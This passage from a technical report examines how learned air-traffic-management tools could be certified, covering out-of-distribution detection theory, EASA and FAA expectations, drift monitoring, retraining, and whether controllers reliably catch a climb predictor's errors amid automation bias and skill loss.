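Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when OOD detection can be learned. In their framework, an algorithm trains only on familiar data and is then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share of inputs comes from another source. The task is learnable if, as training data grow, the algorithm approaches the best result any detector of its type could achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

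They prove that this is impossible if nothing restricts those sources. The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, two flights to Tokyo might have the same aircraft type and temperature, but one carries extra fuel for a longer route that is absent from the training data. If fuel is not among the inputs, any detector must treat the flights alike, so it will either accept the unfamiliar one or flag the familiar one. The better choice depends on which kind of flight is more common in operation, and more training data would not show this because they would contain only the familiar kind.

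Fang and colleagues also prove that the task can be impossible to learn even when the two sources never overlap. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A climb model technically meets that condition because computers store numbers with limited precision. But six inputs with 100 possible values each already make a trillion combinations, so the result gives a developer little practical reassurance.

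They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One favourable case is when there is a limited set of familiar image sources and unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere and that different situations need different designs. Their theorems concern unfamiliar categories, so they do not apply directly to climb prediction, which has none, but the problem of overlap still applies.

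Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They point out that detection works reasonably well in practice, although theory has been highly pessimistic. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, several negative results become positive. This is less useful to an applicant than to researchers, because an applicant has to tell an authority how much data is enough before knowing which case will arise.

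### What EASA and the FAA ask for

EASA's Issue 02 objective on monitoring inputs sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate. EASA's study with Daedalean describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors as statistical tests that provide evidence rather than definite yes-or-no answers. It therefore recommends that developers analyse a detector's error rates in the same way as those of the model it protects. It also recommends that a network and its OOD monitor together have a relatively high assurance level, and that adding an external safety monitor should not lower that level.

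Other engineers have relied much less on out-of-distribution detection. The study describes an automated taxiing system that stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it is too far from the centreline, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. Its designers did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety. This approach seems the right starting point for ATM too, because the essential protection comes from checks that engineers can assure by ordinary methods.

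The FAA's roadmap sets no comparable requirement, but one of its examples suggests how the agency might apply its existing rules. If a pilot-health monitor works better for some ethnic groups than for others, the designer must show that it performs its function for all pilots. By the same logic, a developer could not excuse a climb model's poor results for one group of flights by promising that an alarm would sound.

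Neither agency has said what evidence for a detector would be enough. A regulator could reasonably judge it by what the applicant claims.

| Claim about the monitor | Possible evidence | Could a regulator accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects every input outside the declared limits | Traceable code and ordinary tests | Yes, today |
| It flags fewer than one familiar flight in 1,000 | Several years of archived traffic, analysed by day | Yes, while traffic stays similar |
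| It catches most of the model's dangerous errors | The model's recorded errors, with separate results for rare groups | Yes, for the groups tested |
| It recognises a new airport or aircraft type | Repeated trials that leave one airport or type out of training | Yes, for changes of that kind |
| It recognises any unfamiliar flight | None | No |

The most informative trials leave part of the data out of training. For example, a developer removes all flights from one airport, trains the model and the detector on the rest, and checks whether the detector flags the missing airport's flights where the model does badly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one such change in 20, the developer needs about 60 successes in a row. Each has to be a separate change, because 60 flights from one airport are nearly the same test repeated. A European data set contains enough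 airports for this but too few airspace closures or pandemics, so for events of that kind a provider can only replay the few that have happened and check that the result is sensible.

### Slow drift

Some changes, such as ageing fleets, adjustments to airline fuel policies and warmer summers, are too gradual for any single flight to stand out. EASA says applicants should use recorded data to evaluate, for example, whether a system's inputs have drifted from the assumptions behind the ODD. For aircraft, it suggests checking for drift through an existing maintenance procedure, but it says it has yet to develop specific guidance for other domains, including ATM. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which draws on existing standards and expert interviews, likewise finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is vague or left to developers and operators to devise.

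The monthly check suggested earlier, with a limit of 200 feet per minute for each aircraft type, would miss a small but lasting change. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to it. Guo and Su built their road-traffic detector on this method. Each day, the provider updates a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the day's average overstatement of the climb rate and k is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose the average is normally zero and varies from day to day by about 17 feet per minute, mostly because of the weather. The provider sets k at 10 and raises an alarm when the total passes 100. If airlines begin to climb 20 feet per minute more slowly, the total grows by about 10 a day and triggers the alarm after ten or eleven days on average. If traffic did not change, a false alarm would occur less than once in ten years, provided that one day's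 average does not depend on the previous day's. A heatwave would break that assumption, so the provider would need a higher limit or a correction for temperature.

The provider should run a separate total for each important group of flights. If only long-haul departures, which make up 2 percent of traffic, start climbing 300 feet per minute more slowly, the overall average changes by only 6 feet per minute. That is less than the allowance, so the overall total would probably never trigger the alarm.

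### When retraining is a new change

Retraining in response to drift can make a model less accurate if the change is temporary. A model retrained on flights from 2020, when aircraft were lighter because they carried fewer passengers, would have overstated climb rates once passengers returned. If the new training data include months of spoofed positions, the updated monitor will also no longer flag them as unfamiliar. Before retraining, an engineer therefore has to establish why the traffic changed and whether the change is likely to last.

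On a plain reading of Regulation 2017/373, installing new weights, moving the detector's alarm threshold or updating a conformal margin is always a change, however small the difference in behaviour. Collecting data and training a candidate model offline are not changes, because they leave the operational system as it was.

Issue 02 indicates how much evidence EASA might want. It covers four ways of reusing an approved model: at a new site, for a new function, after an update to the development software, and on a different operational platform. None of these exactly matches seasonal retraining at the same site, but the software update is close. For a software update, EASA expects no new data collection but still applies almost all of its learning and implementation objectives. Seasonal retraining also adds new records, so the data objectives should apply as well.

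The objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply to all four kinds of reuse. This fits Guérin and colleagues' argument, because a new model makes different errors and may need a different monitor. A provider that retrained its climb predictor but kept the old detector would have no evidence that the two still worked together.

To avoid repeating the full process for every update, the provider and its authority could agree in advance on a retraining procedure that fixes the data sources, the network's structure and the acceptance tests. The tests could require that the dangerous-error rate not rise in any group of flights and that the monitor pass its own trials again with the new model. The provider would also keep the old weights ready to reinstall. The authority could then examine the procedure once and review later updates only if they failed a test or went beyond the agreed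 procedure. EASA's second rulemaking proposal would be the natural place for such an arrangement. Until EASA's rules provide for one, each provider has to negotiate it with its own authority.

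## Is the controller an adequate safeguard?

When a monitor misses an unfamiliar flight, the controller is usually the next defence, and many approval arguments for learned components depend on this. In some cases, a person reviews each recommendation before it takes effect, as the FAA says of SMART. In others, such as the climb predictor, the provider relies on controllers to notice when the tool is wrong.

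### How a reviewer lowers the assurance level

Under ED-153, a controller who catches nine errors in ten makes the worst effect of a software failure ten times less likely, so the provider can justify a lower assurance level and collect less evidence. Authorities reason in a similar way about whether a tool needs certification at all. In SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a report from a European research project, the UK CAA reviewed an assistant for en-route control and found that national authorities have no dedicated certification route for purely advisory tools that forecast traffic complexity. Certification becomes a higher priority once a tool goes beyond advice and plays a primary part in safety-critical work.

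The reasoning is sound if four conditions hold. Controllers need enough time to notice an error and act on it, and the earlier takeover calculation shows how quickly that time runs out. They need information that does not come from the tool, because they cannot find an error in a prediction by looking at the prediction alone. They need the skill to form a different view and the confidence to act on it. The provider also needs a record of disagreements. Without one, it cannot tell whether controllers checked the recommendations they accepted.

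The climb predictor poses an extra difficulty because its dangerous error is a missed conflict, which gives the controller nothing to review. No controller has time to recheck every pair of aircraft that the tool has not flagged.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They distinguished complacency, in which people rely on automation and monitor it too little, from automation bias, in which they adopt its advice without checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on language models, summarises them as arguing that both come from how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice does not cure it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded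 that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either.

A controller handling 15 aircraft has good reason to pay less attention to something a tool nearly always gets right. Saving attention is also one of the main reasons to buy the tool, but the safety argument depends on controllers still watching the climbs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is very different from controlling traffic, but effort matters in a control room too, where stopping a climb takes one radio call and resuming it takes another. The size of this bias towards accepting suggestions also appears to vary with the task, the interface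 and how accountable people are, so a provider cannot rely on a figure measured in another field.

European law does little to address automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the bias. This requirement applies to ATM only indirectly, through Article 108. If instructions do not prevent the bias, making controllers aware of it will not help much.

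### Experiments with conflict-resolution advice

Current en-route tools typically show which aircraft are in conflict and leave the solution to the controller. Two SESAR projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, tested tools that also propose a solution.

The MAHALO project tested whether controllers respond better to advice in their own style and to advice with more explanation. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent through 18 short runs and responded to one recommended turn in each.

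The advice followed either the individual controller's habits, the group's habits, or an optimising model that used no data from controllers. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model of each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in that controller's earlier solutions. The display showed the proposed heading either alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

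ARTIMATION compared three displays of solutions from a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. The algorithm had not learned from data, so the experiment is evidence about explanations rather than about learned components. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes tests with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The simplest display showed only the solution. A heat map also showed the safe and dangerous areas the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard set out the steps, a less efficient alternative and the latest time to act.

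| What changed | Acceptance | Workload | Catching wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in the controller's own style (MAHALO) | Swedish controllers mostly accepted it unchanged; Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in one of two scenarios | Lower in one of four comparisons | No result reported |
| More explanation (MAHALO) | No consistent effect | No overall effect | No result reported |
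| More explanation (ARTIMATION) | Lower among experts; no significant difference among students | Some participants expected it to rise | No result reported |

A safety case needs the last column. Higher acceptance helps when the advice is good, but controllers must also reject bad advice to be an adequate safeguard. A change that made them accept everything would raise acceptance while removing the safeguard.

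MAHALO's results suggest that controllers judged advice largely by whether it left the distance they liked between aircraft. In the Italian scenario where they preferred the optimised advice, it aimed for 6.6 nautical miles, and they changed the resulting distance by 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advice. In one Swedish scenario, the optimised advice aimed for 10.7 miles, and controllers changed that distance by 2.02 miles, compared with 0.70 miles for personal advice. A controller who rejects advice has therefore not necessarily found an error in it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on both projects, reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they would have solved the conflict differently.

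Controllers may also distrust advice because of where it comes from. In the MUFASA project, 16 controllers responded faster and agreed more when the "automated" advice was a disguised replay of their own solution. Yet some rejected their own solutions because they believed a machine had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a further study with 14 controllers to find out why, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

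The case for explanations is better than their effect on acceptance suggests. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then reject it. In MAHALO, controllers whose usual separation distance was far from the optimised advice's target tended to alter the advice more as the display gave more detail. But explanations take time to read, and all 11 ARTIMATION experts preferred the display without one, mainly because it let them decide faster. Participants also warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar, and that the storyboard could hold their attention for too long.

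Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that the greatest benefit came from advice closely matched to the controller, with little explanation, and that an effective system does not necessarily need to be transparent. That is reasonable for a tool that works, but a safety case is concerned with the occasions when the tool fails, and matched advice may then be a disadvantage. If a controller habitually assumes that departures climb at the typical rate, advice matched to that controller will rest on the same assumption, and neither the controller nor the tool will catch the other's mistake. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. This saves effort, but the controller no longer starts from an independent view.

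In the more recent *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight controllers from four countries about their need for explanations in 11 situations. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Controllers were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment, so an explanation is unlikely to expose an error that the controller and the tool share.

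These studies were all short, mostly with people new to the tools. The experts were sceptical, and ARTIMATION's experts agreed with the advice less often than the students did. This is encouraging for the controller as a safeguard, but a few hours of use cannot show how closely the same people would check a tool's advice after it had been good for five years. ARTIMATION's participants warned that controllers who came to trust such a tool might carry out its suggestions without checking them.

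### How often would a controller catch the slow climb?

In the climb example, the network overstates the climb rate by 500 feet per minute and the tool shows no conflict. A controller who saw only the tool's result would have nothing to check it against and would catch none of these errors. Real radar displays also show each aircraft's measured altitude, so the controller has a chance of catching them.

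An estimate needs some assumptions. After one minute the aircraft is 500 feet below its predicted altitude, and suppose that a controller could notice the difference from then on. To stop the climb comfortably at 29,000 feet, the controller should act within three and a half minutes. That leaves 150 seconds, or three looks if the controller checks each aircraft every 50 seconds. If the chance of noticing on each look is p and the looks are independent, the chance of catching the error in k looks is

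$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The values of p below are guesses. The last column gives the model's recalculated share of the safety target. That share was one hidden conflict in 100,000 climbs when the controller caught nine errors in ten.

| What the controller sees and does | p | Looks | Errors caught | Climbs per hidden conflict the model must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the tool's result | 0 | 3 | 0% | 1,000,000 |
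| Sees radar altitudes and checks every climb | 0.6 | 3 | 94% | 64,000 |
| Sees radar altitudes but usually relies on the tool | 0.2 | 3 | 49% | 512,000 |
| Relies on the tool and is busy with another conflict | 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 800,000 |

A careful controller does slightly better than the safety case assumed. A controller who relies on the tool catches about half the errors, so the model must be eight times more reliable than with a careful controller. At 1,000 climbs a day, the provider would need over four years of failure-free test climbs instead of about six months, even if every climb were independent.

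A controller's repeated looks at the same climb are unlikely to be independent, because a controller who has dismissed the climb once will probably dismiss it again. Attention also varies during a shift. Suppose controllers check every climb three quarters of the time and rely on the tool the rest of the time. They would miss 18 percent of the errors overall, and nearly three quarters of those misses would come from the periods of reliance. If those periods fall on busy, hot afternoons, when the model is also at its worst, controllers would miss even more errors.

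A provider can replace the guesses with measurements by planting errors in a simulator. If 29 controllers each met one wrong climb prediction during an otherwise normal session and all 29 caught it, the provider could claim with 95 percent confidence that controllers catch at least 90 percent of such errors. MAHALO recruited more than 29 people. Mercer, Homola and colleagues at NASA varied the traffic density, the length of each run, and whether controllers helped detect conflicts before resolving them. Varying the same factors would help here, since attention probably fades in long, quiet sessions. Each controller should meet very few planted errors, because someone who has just caught one will look harder for the next.

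After the tool enters service, the provider could find every climb where the model was badly wrong and another aircraft was nearby, and check whether the controller acted before the short-term conflict alert sounded. In the SafeTeam report, the CAA suggests tracking the number of controller interventions. That number is less informative on its own, since it could fall because the tool has improved or because controllers have stopped checking it.

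### EASA's human-factors objectives

EASA's human-factors requirements are lightest for the tools whose reliance on the controller is least obvious. EASA expects Level 1A tools, such as the climb predictor, to have no effect on how people work, so Issue 02 adds no human-factors guidance for them and refers applicants to existing rules on interface design. Those rules exist for cockpits, but EASA acknowledges that for ATM, Regulation 2017/373 contains no requirement to consider human factors when designing equipment. EASA suggests using SESAR's human performance assessment process or EUROCONTROL's human factors method instead.

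The assumption of no effect is plausible on the first day, when the display looks the same as before. It becomes doubtful once controllers learn that the new predictions are usually better and start watching climbs less closely. EASA could close this gap by applying human-factors objectives whenever a safety case relies on a person to catch the tool's errors, regardless of the AI level.

EASA sets objectives for explanations from Level 1B upwards. Objective EXP-12 requires an explanation to help users assess whether a decision or action is appropriate, which is a better test than whether they accept it. Other objectives cover the amount of detail, the timing and the ability to ask for more. EASA accepts that a long explanation loses its value in an urgent situation and that some explanations should come afterwards, which fits what the ARTIMATION experts said. Objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19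 require training in handling the monitor's outputs, and timely information when the system operates in unsafe conditions.

At Level 2, EASA describes the person and the system as a team that works towards the user's goal at 2A (cooperation) and a shared goal at 2B (collaboration). Objective HF-04 requires the system to be able to ask the user to cross-check certain decisions, as a colleague would under the two-person rule in today's operations. Under Objective HF-05, the system should also recognise when a controller's plan for a complex situation is poor, propose a better one with reasons, and respond properly if the controller rejects it.

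This could catch human errors that no current tool catches. It also takes time, and some ARTIMATION participants said that a proposal different from their own made them think twice or doubt their solution. EASA expects users to become more likely to follow wrong advice as systems move from Level 1B to 2B, and warns that people may leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it.

None of this gives the safety case a figure for how often controllers will catch errors. The cockpit guidance that EASA builds on treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict, but a provider that assumes controllers will catch nine errors in ten is predicting how often they will miss one.

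### What controllers' organisations ask for

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has long held that automation should support controllers and keep them involved in decisions. Under its policy, controllers should also not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. This is close to the condition on independent information, but framed as a matter of fairness. However, the SafeTeam Consortium reports that controllers are now liable for decisions on conflicts, and that nobody has yet defined how tool developers and service providers would share that liability.

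The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), which represents FAA controllers, says the agency did not consult it on SMART. Both organisations have members' jobs and legal positions to protect, but their demands would also improve the evidence. Controllers know which data they look at in a busy sector, and a developer who never asks them may base a safety case on a check that controllers don't perform.

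### Loss of skill

Controllers can judge a climb independently because they have spent years working out in their heads where aircraft will be. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that uses air traffic control as an example, describes AI that would free controllers from relying on these mental simulations. Without that practice, they would gradually become less able to notice a wrong prediction.

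Controllers who use a good tool also get little practice in catching its dangerous errors. If a model error hides a conflict once in 100,000 climbs, a centre with 1,000 climbs a day will have one about every 100 days. With 200 controllers, each would meet one every 55 years on average, so most would retire without meeting any. Harmless errors are far more common, and a provider could give controllers practice by showing them recent climbs that the model got badly wrong.

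New staff failing to develop skills may be a bigger concern than experienced staff forgetting them. In ARTIMATION, experts compared the tool's solution with their own and expected theirs to be better, while students gave both equal weight and trusted the tool's advice more than the experts did. The students had not learned the job using the tool, so inexperience may explain the difference. But two participants warned that trainees who use such tools too early could copy the tool's strategy before developing their own.

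Suppose a centre replaces 5 percent of its controllers each year. After ten years, about 40 percent of the staff will never have worked there without the climb predictor. If the longer-serving controllers still check every climb and the newer ones usually rely on the tool, the share of errors that controllers miss will have risen from 6 to 24 percent, with no change to the software. A provider can counter this by teaching trainees to predict climbs before they use the tool and scheduling regular simulator sessions without it, and can check for a decline by repeating the planted-error trial every year or two. If controllers then catch fewer errors than the safety case assumes, the provider has to restore their performance or show that the model is more reliable than the safety case originally required.
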